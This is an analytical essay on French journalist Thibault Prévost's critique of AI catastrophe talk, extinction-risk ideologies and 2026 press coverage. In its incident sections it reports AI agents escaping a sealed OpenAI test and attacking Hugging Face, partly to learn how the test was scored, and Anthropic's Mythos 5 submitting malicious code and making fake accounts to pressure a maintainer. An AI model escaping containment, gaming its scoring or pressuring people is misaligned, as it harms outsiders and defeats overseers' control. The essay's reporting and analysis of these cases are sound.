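# Thibault Prévost's journalism on artificial intelligence and Silicon Valley

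## Prévost, Arrêt sur images and the 2024 book

Thibault Prévost is a French freelance journalist who writes about digital technology and the people who get rich from it. He writes the column "Clic gauche" ("left click", a pun on the political left) for Arrêt sur images, a subscription website that criticises how the French media report the news. In October 2024 the Montreal publisher Lux published his book *Les prophètes de l'IA* ("The Prophets of AI"), subtitled "Why Silicon Valley is selling us the apocalypse" in English translation. Prévost argues that the AI industry profits from stories about the end of the world because they help it keep control of a technology whose real dangers are political.

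In its author note, Lux says Prévost has worked for various French media for ten years, and names one of them, Arrêt sur images. If the note is as old as the book, his career began around 2014, some eight years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and made generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) mainstream news. He therefore came to the subject as a technology reporter, and he writes about it for a site that mainly covers the behaviour of other journalists.

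Arrêt sur images, "freeze-frame" in English, began as a television programme. Daniel Schneidermann, who had written daily television criticism for *Le Monde* since 1992, created it in 1995 and presented it on the public channel that later became France 5. France 5 cancelled the programme in 2007. Schneidermann moved it to the web within months, and many readers subscribed although the big media barely mentioned the launch. Subscriptions still fund the site. The editors describe their work as independent media criticism through investigations, analyses, columns and broadcasts in their presentation of *Et si on en finissait avec les pseudos chaines d'info ?*, a November 2026 programme whose title proposes doing away with "pseudo news channels". Some of the site's work is free, including *Le 7/8, la matinale d'ASI*, a live morning show about the news and how the media manufacture it, which Schneidermann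 hosts with Louisa Yousfi from Monday to Thursday.

*Sur BFM, Sonia Mabrouk en tête-à-tête avec l'extrême droite*, an article by Trabelsi from the same month, illustrates the method. It reports the site's count of guests on a talk show on BFMTV, a news channel. The far right appeared as often as the whole of the left and got nearly twice as many one-to-one interviews with the presenter. One politician, Robert Ménard, appeared alone every Sunday. Such a count measures who gets airtime and on what terms, regardless of whether the guests are right.

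When a newspaper prints an AI executive's estimate of the odds of human extinction, a columnist with that habit will ask questions that a product reviewer might not: why the executive got the space, who else could have had it, and what the executive's company stands to gain. In September 2026, for instance, Prévost's *L'IA va tous nous tuer* treated a week of alarmed AI coverage as a failure of journalism that delighted the industry. The weakness of this habit is that the critic also has to be right about AI, because nobody can call a report exaggerated without some view of the facts.

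Prévost writes "Clic gauche", one of the site's regular columns. The others include Schneidermann's blog and "Génération ChatGPT". The editors also sort the site's output by theme, including digital technology and data, advertising, and "coups de com'" (publicity stunts). A piece about an AI company's warnings could fit any of these themes, and the book argues in large part that such warnings are publicity stunts.

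### The argument of *Les prophètes de l'IA*

Prévost's book is a little over 200 pages long. Librarians catalogued it under two subject headings, artificial intelligence and the end of the world, and listed it in the Lux series "Futur proche" ("near future").

According to the French description of the OverDrive library e-book, *Les prophètes de l'IA* is about people whom some call doomers (those who expect AI to end in catastrophe), others call techno-oligarchs, and Prévost calls prophets. They include engineers, philosophers, company heads and billionaires. The description says that most are white men from the academic and business elites, with backgrounds at Stanford, Oxford, Harvard or MIT, and that one of them makes a prophecy in the press almost every week.

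Prévost uses the word "prophet" for both doomers who want AI research stopped and chief executives who want to sell more AI, because both tell the public that AI will soon have powers beyond anything human. The label is part of his argument, since it groups together people who disagree about nearly every practical question. Readers who think this disagreement matters more than the similarity will resist the book from its first pages.

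The prophets preach that AI will become so intelligent as to be divine, and will then either save humanity or annihilate it. According to OverDrive's description, AI start-ups now sell investors the imminence of the end times, and the whole technology industry has taken on a religious tone, selling metamorphosis rather than progress, as it used to. Both predictions help sell AI in much the same way. Whether investors hear that a product may cure every disease or that it may kill everyone, they are being told that it is the most powerful product ever made.

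ChatGPT and its rivals entered public debate in 2023. According to Lux's summary, the people who had developed the software and grown richer from it then announced that it could wipe us all out and called for a moratorium on research. This combines two events. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. In May those three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but did not ask for a moratorium. So the executives with most to gain from the warning had mostly not asked anyone to stop. This undermines the summary's wording more than the argument, since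 a warning that requires nothing of a company is what one would expect from a sales pitch.

The book must then connect fear to power. Lux calls the technology magnates child kings who have seized power with everyone's permission, and who now play messiah "to feed the shock and awe" and keep control of their tool. The link between awe and control has to be inferred. People who believe that a technology could kill everyone will want careful people in charge of it, and whoever built it and openly warned of the danger will look most competent. A company in that position can ask for trust, money and a role in writing government rules. Critics start to speak of regulatory capture when companies have such a role, meaning that firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

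Prévost also claims flatly that AI cannot bring about the end of the world, whatever its makers say. His commercial argument does not depend on this claim, since a warning can be both profitable and true, as when makers of smoke alarms warn about fire. His accusation of bad faith depends on it much more, because if the danger is real, warning the public is a service even if it also raises the company's valuation. Most objections to the book target this claim about the technology.

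The last step is the threat that Prévost does believe in, to civil society and to freedom. The two descriptions of the book differ slightly on where it comes from. In Lux's English summary, the tool is the threat. In the French text, the threat comes from the prophets, who want the public to believe they are all-powerful so that they can impose their power more easily. If the tool is the danger, a government might regulate what AI systems may do, such as whom the police may watch with them or which decisions about benefits they may make. If the prophets are the danger, better rules for the software would not remove it, and the remedy has to do with ownership and wealth. Lux calls the whole problem an "amalgam of authoritarianism and capitalism", which is closer to the French text's description.

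### Extinction risk, longtermism and TESCREAL

Calling someone a prophet implies a creed, and three terms describe the one at issue here. *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (Midlane, 2025) gives the fullest plain-language account of them, in an interview with an opponent, Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of the idea of human extinction. Torres used to believe most of what the interview describes. They worked as a research assistant to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, considered themselves a longtermist before the word existed, and began to criticise the movement publicly at the end of 2019. Asked why they had started a podcast on the subject, Torres said the aim was to destroy the movement, then admitted that this was a bit grandiose.

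Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The scenario usually involves superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, which either gives people immortality and abundance or becomes too clever to control and perhaps decides to destroy them. People in the field half-jokingly call their personal estimate of the odds of disaster p(doom). Existential risk, a term introduced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is broader. In Torres's telling, it includes any event that would stop humanity from building a utopia among the stars. By that standard, a world in which everyone lived on safely but almost nothing new was ever invented could count as a catastrophe. One of Bostrom's papers even lists "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones. Jacobin (2025) reports Torres's argument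 that many Silicon Valley leaders look forward to a future in which digital beings replace biological humans, which would make human extinction part of their plan.

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time or, in its radical form, the top priority. Longtermists reason that if humanity spreads through space and lasts for millions of years, almost everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, so anyone who wants to help the most people should put future generations first. A tiny reduction in the chance of extinction then outweighs almost any good one could do today. Torres recalls a 2021 article in which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill equated spending small sums on AI safety with saving a trillion lives. Torres objects that such numbers can support nearly any conclusion, and that billionaires like this one because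 it excuses them from worrying about the 700 million people in extreme poverty and justifies the rockets and brain implants they already wanted to build.

Torres and the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven ideologies they regard as one bundle. Transhumanists want to use technology to move beyond the human species, and Torres sees transhumanism as the backbone of the bundle. Extropianism, libertarian and impatient, was the first organised modern transhumanist movement. Singularitarians expect superintelligence to be the great turning point of history. The AI developer Ben Goertzel championed a modern version of cosmism, which calls for re-engineering the universe as well as the species. Rationalism here means an internet community devoted to better reasoning, much of it about AI, and effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how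 money and effort can do the most good. The final L stands for longtermism.

Torres told Midlane that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all came directly out of this movement. This is a strong claim, and the movement's label is one that critics use. The label is open to the same objection as "prophets", because it groups people who want to build AI as fast as possible with people who want to slow it down. But Torres can point to shared vocabulary and to ideas that passed from one group to the next over more than thirty years, so the grouping is based on more than a general resemblance.

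The genealogy also poses a problem for Prévost's thesis. Torres attributes about half of what technology leaders do to capitalism and the other half to utopian belief, but attributes the founding of the AI companies almost entirely to belief. Lux, however, asks in its summary whether the warnings of 2023 were "extreme marketing". Someone who believed in superintelligence before there was anything to sell is not inventing a slogan when they warn about it. Both accounts can be true if the beliefs were sincere and investors then favoured the people who held them, in which case nobody had to lie. That is a weaker charge than cynicism, but it is harder to refute, since evidence that an executive really is frightened would no longer count against it.

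Hubert Guillaud, a French journalist who writes about digital technology, reviewed the book in November 2024 with a different emphasis. He reads Prévost as showing how the future has become a political programme. If that is right, the prophecies can affect policy before anyone knows whether they will come true. A government that believes superintelligence is a few years away will plan its budgets and laws around that date, and will take advice from the companies that predicted it.

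## What the columns argue about AI companies, billionaires and the press

Predictions must reach ministers and voters to shape policy, and they mostly reach them through the news. In mid-September 2026, nearly two years after the book, Prévost addressed this news coverage in a column titled *"L'IA va tous nous tuer" : anatomie d'une faillite journalistique* ("'AI is going to kill us all': anatomy of a journalistic failure"). Arrêt sur images reserves the column for subscribers. Other readers can see only the title and a two-sentence summary, which contain the accusation but not the evidence for it.

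The summary lists three items from the week before: a hack by a "civilisation" of machines, an apocalyptic prophecy by a "whistleblower" from OpenAI and Anthropic, and probabilities of extinction. It describes them as yet another great moment of media panic about AI, to the industry's great pleasure. The summary makes the same claim as the title, that journalists pass on the industry's stories. It also suggests that these stories make the software sound like more than it is, and that the companies gain from both.

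### The coverage of Jacob Coxon

The summary doesn't name the whistleblower or any outlet, but he is almost certainly Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on the night of 8 September, according to *L'IA "pourrait nous tuer d'ici la fin de la décennie"* (Colinmaire, 2026), an article on the French technology site Aruco.

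In a thread on X, Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. Colinmaire's headline omits whose belief this is and states that AI itself "could kill us by the end of the decade". The change is small and isn't unfair to Coxon, who shares the fear. In an interview for CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he said that the development of AI doesn't look that different from "Terminator". But the headline turns a claim about what some engineers believe into a forecast, which has to be checked differently. A reporter can check what the engineers believe by asking other employees, but checking the forecast requires an argument about how the deaths would happen.

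The probabilities raise a similar problem. According to Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), some experts inside the laboratories privately fear a double-digit risk that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. A second safety specialist at Anthropic publicly put a probability on catastrophe, and The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* described shock waves well beyond the AI industry. Nobody has a record of past AI extinctions from which to calculate such a figure, so it mainly expresses how worried an informed person is. It may still be worth printing, because informed people's worry is some evidence of risk. But a newspaper that prints it without explaining where it came from makes it look more precise than it is, and this is probably the best argument for calling the week a journalistic failure.

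"Panic" doesn't describe all of the coverage. Within two days of the resignation, Forlini (2026) complained in the *Fortune* article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had not answered the most essential question, which was what anyone is supposed to do about it. Prévost's title also overstates the claim he is mocking. Aruco, CBS, Open and *Fortune* all wrote that AI "could" kill us. The claim that it is going to is either Prévost's own or taken from a less careful source.

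The piece closest to Prévost's column is Rob Grams's editorial on the Coxon affair, *L'IA va-t-elle vraiment « tous nous tuer » ?* (2026). It appeared a few days earlier, on 11 September, in Frustration Magazine, a left-wing magazine that describes its subject as class war. Grams calls Coxon's statement very sensationalist because it explains neither why nor how AI would kill anyone, and he warns that this sort of buzz has perverse effects. He also discusses the companies' interest in publicity, but he puts the real risks first, and they include loss of control as well as lost jobs, surveillance and ecological damage. He mentions AI systems that might seize power grids or financial markets, on a state's orders or on their own, but says this remains theoretical for now. In his book, Prévost denies outright that AI could end the world. Grams shows that a critic can attack the publicity without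 having to defend that claim.

The book's theory also fits Coxon poorly. The prophets of 2023 who mattered most to its argument ran AI companies, so their warnings could double as advertising, whereas Coxon had just quit his job at one of those companies. In the passage that interested Grams most, Coxon says that Anthropic understands the stakes but is racing to get there first because it believes nobody else will act responsibly. Grams compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is safest for itself and all of them end up worse off. Coxon calls the race a hubristic gamble that a private company should not be taking.

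Prévost would presumably agree with that last point, since a former insider was describing the kind of reasoning Prévost attacks in his book. The quotation marks around "whistleblower" are defensible if the word means someone who reveals hidden facts, since Coxon didn't document any secrets, but they are less fair to what he said about the race.

The column's argument can still hold despite this, because its accusation differs from the book's. If the industry is merely pleased by the panic, Coxon can be entirely sincere, since even a hostile warning advertises the product's power. Prévost thereby shifts the blame from the people who make the prophecies to the journalists who print them. But this makes his claim hard to test. If a company's praise of its own product and an ex-employee's denunciation of it both count as marketing, it is not obvious what coverage a company could dislike. Anthropic's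 conduct that month fits his suspicion but does not confirm it. Its chief executive called for a slowdown on 12 September, and a week later Reuters reported that the company was considering a new model to answer OpenAI's latest, as Imperatrice (2026) noted in *Anthropic appelle à ralentir la course à l'IA*.

### A "civilisation" of machines

The hack mentioned in the summary is probably the one from July 2026. According to Grams, OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that can pursue a goal by acting on their own) in an environment meant to be sealed off, but the agents got onto the internet and broke into several companies' systems. Grams mentions both the hack and Coxon in the same editorial, so the story was still circulating in the week Prévost was writing about. It is unclear who first called the agents a "civilisation".

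In the public text, Prévost objects to the word "civilisation" only by putting it in quotation marks, but the word is misleading in two ways. A civilisation has members, a history and purposes of its own, so using the word for a group of programs assumes that they are something like a people, which is the point in dispute. The word also shifts responsibility for the attack away from OpenAI, which built the agents, set them a task and ran a test that failed to contain them. If a "civilisation" of machines carried out the attack, OpenAI starts to look like a witness, or even a victim. For a writer who thinks that the danger lies with the owners of the technology, that is a serious distortion, even if the agents were as capable as the most alarmed reports claimed.

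The argument is limited because the break-in actually happened. In 2024 Prévost was writing about predictions, which he could treat as stories because nothing had yet happened to check them against. Even without the grand word, the July hack involved software that got out of a test and attacked outsiders. The claim that chatbots are oversold does not address this, because the question is now both whether a program that writes fluent text understands anything and what a program can do when someone connects it to other computers.

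Grams also discusses Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company altered in 2025 to make its answers less progressive. Grok then defended Palestine and denounced its makers' attempts at censorship. Grams takes this as an early sign of a technology escaping its creators, because the system had become too complex for its developers to master. The facts also fit a simpler explanation, that the company adjusted a product and did it badly. Engineers usually learn to avoid such mistakes, whereas Grams expects the difficulty to grow with the complexity of the system. The case suits Prévost's politics better than his view of the technology, because a billionaire tried to change the opinions that a widely used product expresses and was stopped mainly by the failure of the change itself.

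### Billionaires and the word "technofascism"

The column's summary refers to "the industry", while the claim about individual billionaires comes from Prévost's book, which argues that awe at the technology helps its owners keep control of it. In September 2025, eleven months after that book appeared, Divergences published *Apocalypse nerds*, in which two other French journalists, Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet, make a similar argument. The subtitle describes it as an account of how the "techno-fascists" took power.

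Technofascism is a disputed label for the alliance of technology billionaires with authoritarian politics. Tesquet came to the subject through long work on surveillance technology, and Hadjadji after writing a book against cryptocurrency, according to OpenAgenda's *Discussion autour du livre "Apocalypse nerds"*, which announces an October event with both journalists. It advertises a discussion of Silicon Valley's ideological oddities and the racist, eugenicist and authoritarian politics that follow from them. These themes overlap with what Torres says about the TESCREAL bundle, and so with Prévost's account of his prophets.

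Hadjadji and Tesquet, however, look for power mainly in the state. The description of a podcast episode with them on Ausha mentions migration policy, purges of the state, the privatisation of its core functions, and surveillance. It presents technofascism as a political phenomenon that already exists in the United States and has begun to spread to Europe. In Prévost's account, magnates gain power by influencing what people believe, so they need the press to give them an audience. A firm that sells surveillance software to an immigration agency doesn't need one. If newspapers stopped printing the odds of extinction, Prévost's magnates would lose part of their influence over the public, but most of what Hadjadji and Tesquet describe could continue.

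Prévost's work is distinctive for its media criticism, which can show how a company came to seem indispensable. Media criticism is less useful for explaining what happens after the company has its contract, and this limits his account.

The two books also differ in vocabulary. The summary of Prévost's book in Lux Éditeur's *Foreign Rights* catalogue uses "techno-oligarchs" for the magnates, a word that refers to rule by a rich few and doesn't imply fascism. The term commits him to less than "fascism" would, since a charge of fascism requires evidence of more than wealth and contempt for regulators. Even sympathetic writers disagree about what the evidence shows. The Ausha description presents the second Trump administration, the accelerationism of the elites (their wish to speed technology up whatever it disrupts) and the power of technology as one coherent project. The introduction to *L'avenir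 du technofascisme*, Missika and Verdier's (2026) interview with Hadjadji and Tesquet, describes a looser coalition of reactionaries and apostles of technology who share enemies, such as democratic institutions and international law, rather than principles. Such a coalition could break up once it has beaten its enemies, so it would be less likely to last than a coherent project.

Scholars and essayists are similarly divided over the term "technofascism". Durand Folco (2026), in *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, accepts it and traces technofascism to a convergence between Silicon Valley's elites and the authoritarian populism of the Trump administration. Chatonsky, in *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme*, thinks the term's popularity shows its weakness as a concept. In this view, it offers an immediate, almost journalistic reading of events, in which people see Musk, Peter Thiel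 and Marc Andreessen rally to Trump and name what they see. Regnauld (2026), in *La sommation technologique*, prefers an older idea, "reactionary modernism", which the historian Jeffrey Herf used for the cult of technology among the forerunners of Nazism. Regnauld sees no paradox in advanced technology serving a conservative restoration, but adds that this is one of several ideological tendencies in the technology world.

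Regnauld's caution applies to Prévost too. The September summary uses "the industry" to cover both Anthropic, whose chief executive was asking for a slowdown, and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped in July, on the assumption that the same headlines please both companies.

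## Does talk of AI catastrophe serve the companies?

Prévost's case against the AI industry combines three claims: companies gain by warning that their products could end the world, the warnings are untrue, and the alarm distracts from harm that AI already does. Any of these could be true without the other two. The events of 2026 gave him much better evidence that companies gain from the warnings than that the warnings are untrue.

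### What the companies gain

In June 2026 Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, accused his American rivals of "marketing of fear", as franceinfo reported in *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for regulation, and Mensch said they simply wanted to stop competitors from catching up. This is the usual charge of regulatory capture, and the mechanism is plausible. Safety tests, audits and lawyers cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so rules that a market leader can easily afford to follow can keep smaller competitors out.

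Mensch competes with both companies, however, and would probably save money if the rules never came, so his claims deserve the same skepticism he applies to theirs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also has a partial answer. According to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, he repeatedly argues that rules should go easy on smaller companies that don't work on the most advanced models. That would spare a start-up with a modest product, but it would do less for a company like Mistral, which would become subject to the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders.

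Amodei gave critics much more material on 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) noted that the 3,800-word essay appeared days after Coxon's resignation. Amodei wrote that he was calling for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek terms with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

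He also wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If racing makes companies careless, an obvious remedy is an agreement under which none of them falls behind. But an agreement among market leaders to limit how fast they improve their products is roughly what competition law exists to prevent, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The same proposal can be a safety measure and also suit the firms that are already ahead.

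Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call. The French press was suspicious. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Dario a raison »*, asked why the companies agreed so closely, and why at that moment. Hermann (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI et Elon Musk veulent ralentir sur l’IA*, saw economic and geopolitical interests behind the talk of safety, and reported that the White House had said no. According to Imperatrice, Anthropic was considering a new model a week later. Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, so this is less hypocritical than it looks. The episode mostly shows how little his call required of Anthropic in the short run.

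Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, made a more careful case against the essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But he objects that Amodei puts ambition ahead of his fear, since he "is not worried enough to delay going public", and that every proposal benefits Anthropic. Under these proposals, the government would require Anthropic's rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has.

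Karpf is especially critical of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without that backing still need someone to pay them. If the industry's funders match its salaries, the evaluators depend on the people they are checking, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf compares them instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. He would rather the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, hold the companies liable for harm their products cause.

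Anthropic was preparing to go public when the essay appeared, and Karpf notes that the company was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Amodei apparently did not expect public alarm to frighten investors away. It is harder to tell whether the alarm would attract them. Karpf also mentions that Anthropic had had two profitable quarters in a row and was beating OpenAI, which would be reason enough to buy the shares.

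Amodei acknowledges in the essay that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. Mensch and Karpf both suspect the company of seeking rules for its own benefit, but Mensch was attacking a request for regulation, while Karpf thinks Anthropic is asking for too little government. Prévost's politics put him near Karpf, though the same accusation is also useful to a rival company. Regulatory capture also requires influence over government, and the White House's refusal suggests that the warnings had not yet gained Anthropic much there.

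Scholars have also arrived at Prévost's vocabulary, using different methods. In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) apply methods from biblical exegesis to the posts, books and interviews of AI leaders. They find that these leaders follow the pattern of the Hebrew prophets, who spoke in times of crisis, announced doom and offered a way through it. They argue that the industry draws power from this pattern, and cite the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's point that vagueness about what "AI" is helps those who promote it.

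The article supports the claim that prophecy confers authority. It gives less support to the suspicion that talk of catastrophe is "extreme marketing", because its authors say that the AI leaders follow the pattern "consciously or not" and that none of them openly ties himself to the biblical tradition. Close reading also cannot show how much money or influence a prophecy brings in, or whether a warning that sounds like Jeremiah's is right.

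### Whether the gain makes the warnings false

People who take catastrophic risk seriously can accept nearly all of this. They reply that a speaker's interest in a claim makes their testimony weaker evidence but doesn't change the facts. If an executive would issue the same warning whether or not the danger were real, the warning is not evidence either way, and a sensible listener would ignore it and look to other sources.

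Many people who worry about AI catastrophe have little financial stake in the AI companies. In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 percent. The figure is no more reliable than other such estimates, and researchers have careers and grants to protect, but most of them would gain little from a higher valuation of OpenAI. Specialists don't all agree about what to fear. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes one who thinks the biggest risk is that people rule catastrophe out, and another who worries more about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

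Matthew Butterick's view is useful here because his interests are opposed to those of the AI companies. He is a lawyer who helped start the wave of copyright suits against them and is co-counsel in eight. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), published on the same day as Amodei's essay, he recalls saying in 2024 that a catastrophe was much more likely to come from a failure of alignment (making a system reliably do what its makers intend) than from a malignant machine. He writes that this prediction is, in some sense, ripening. He also complains that the press keeps returning to science-fiction scenarios, which express fear but don't help anyone change policy. Butterick therefore agrees with Prévost about the coverage but, unlike him, does not deny the danger.

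*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics who wanted the subject dropped, argues that the bigger a possible disaster is, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. To dismiss extinction as a sales pitch, Prévost therefore also needs to show that it is close to impossible, and evidence that somebody profits from talking about it doesn't show that.

### The incidents of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, both sides had an event to investigate as well as predictions. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI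 had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them went on to join the attack.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in those experiments, so most never took part. Of the 533 that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent quickly joined it. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. They acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that this was outside their assignment.

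The investigation calls for some caution. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential material. There was so much data that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. Hermann says many points in the report are open to dispute, and Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who denies that METR is meaningfully independent of Anthropic.

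These doubts concern why the agents broke in more than whether they did. OpenAI admitted the intrusion. Hugging Face, which had no reason to exaggerate what OpenAI's software could do, confirmed it and reported that the intruders had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Amodei drew a much larger conclusion from the same incident. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even that scenario falls well short of extinction. It assumes that agents will become more capable while behaving just as badly. The METR team did not test that assumption or investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Prévost's suspicion applies best to Amodei's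 step from a documented break-in to a forecast.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department and sells no model. It also had reason to keep quiet about the misconduct in July, which took place in its own tests. According to AISI (2026), in the most serious case Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Nobody was harmed. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic counted unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, with some safety filters off.

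A model might behave this way because it believes everything in a test is simulated. The institute's researchers examined that explanation in replicas of the original test and published the results in October as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They found that the model did often reason that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

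This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is dangerous only because of who owns it. It is also very different from a machine wanting to destroy humanity, and people made the decisions that put these models in a position to do damage. Anthropic's own cases were similar. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which the company published three days before Amodei's call, describes four occasions on which Anthropic's models got into outsiders' systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. A second search, of about 481 million, found no others as serious.

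### What danger costs a company

The executives who signed the extinction statement in 2023 gave up nothing by signing. Anthropic did make a concession in September 2026, when it promised to admit outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators' duties would include reporting incidents, which could embarrass the company. But Karpf quotes a passage in which Gyges says Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. If Gyges is right, the risk to Anthropic is small.

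California's lawsuit is a better test because OpenAI did not choose it. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for misleading and endangering the public. He called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security, as Huo reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation per known incident, that would come to about $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But the state also wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and to obey court orders about how it operates.

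The complaint's account of undisclosed incidents matters more to Prévost's theory than the money does. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 of them to the public. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, also reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and little else of substance. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI kept about 50 frightening incidents from the public, which would count against the theory that it benefits from fear.

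A narrower version of Prévost's thesis would explain this rather well. A company can profit from danger as long as the danger lies in the future and belongs to the technology in general. A specific past incident with a victim and a responsible engineer mainly brings legal trouble. OpenAI's response to the suit fits this pattern. It defended itself by arguing that the state was targeting a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Amodei had made almost the same point in a September essay to urge everyone to be more careful, writing that it would be a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure.

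### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Long before these incidents, critics had worried that talk of catastrophe would distract from AI's present risks. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

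Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether this happens to ordinary readers. In 2024 they ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated the different risks.

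The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which worried participants more than extinction whichever headlines they had seen. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction. But the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

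This is good evidence against the simplest form of the worry, that frightened readers have no concern left for anything else. It is less informative about Prévost's target, the press and the people who act on what they read there. An online survey with five headlines can't show how newspapers use their limited pages or ministers their limited meetings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, likewise concludes that the study leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

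Philosophers have found gaps in the argument at that level too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps. Someone who blames talk of extinction for distracting society must show that the effect exists, that this talk caused it, and that it distracts from present harms. Investment in AI did boom while people discussed extinction, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. The paper accepts that executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation while recommending self-regulation, and that warnings could do the same if they deal only with imaginary future systems and play down existing ones.

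Experts, at least, don't seem to feel they have to choose between worrying about present harms and worrying about catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to name the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most over five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. The centralisation of power is Prévost's own subject. The attack on Hugging Face was likewise both a present harm to a real company and the main example in Amodei's warning.

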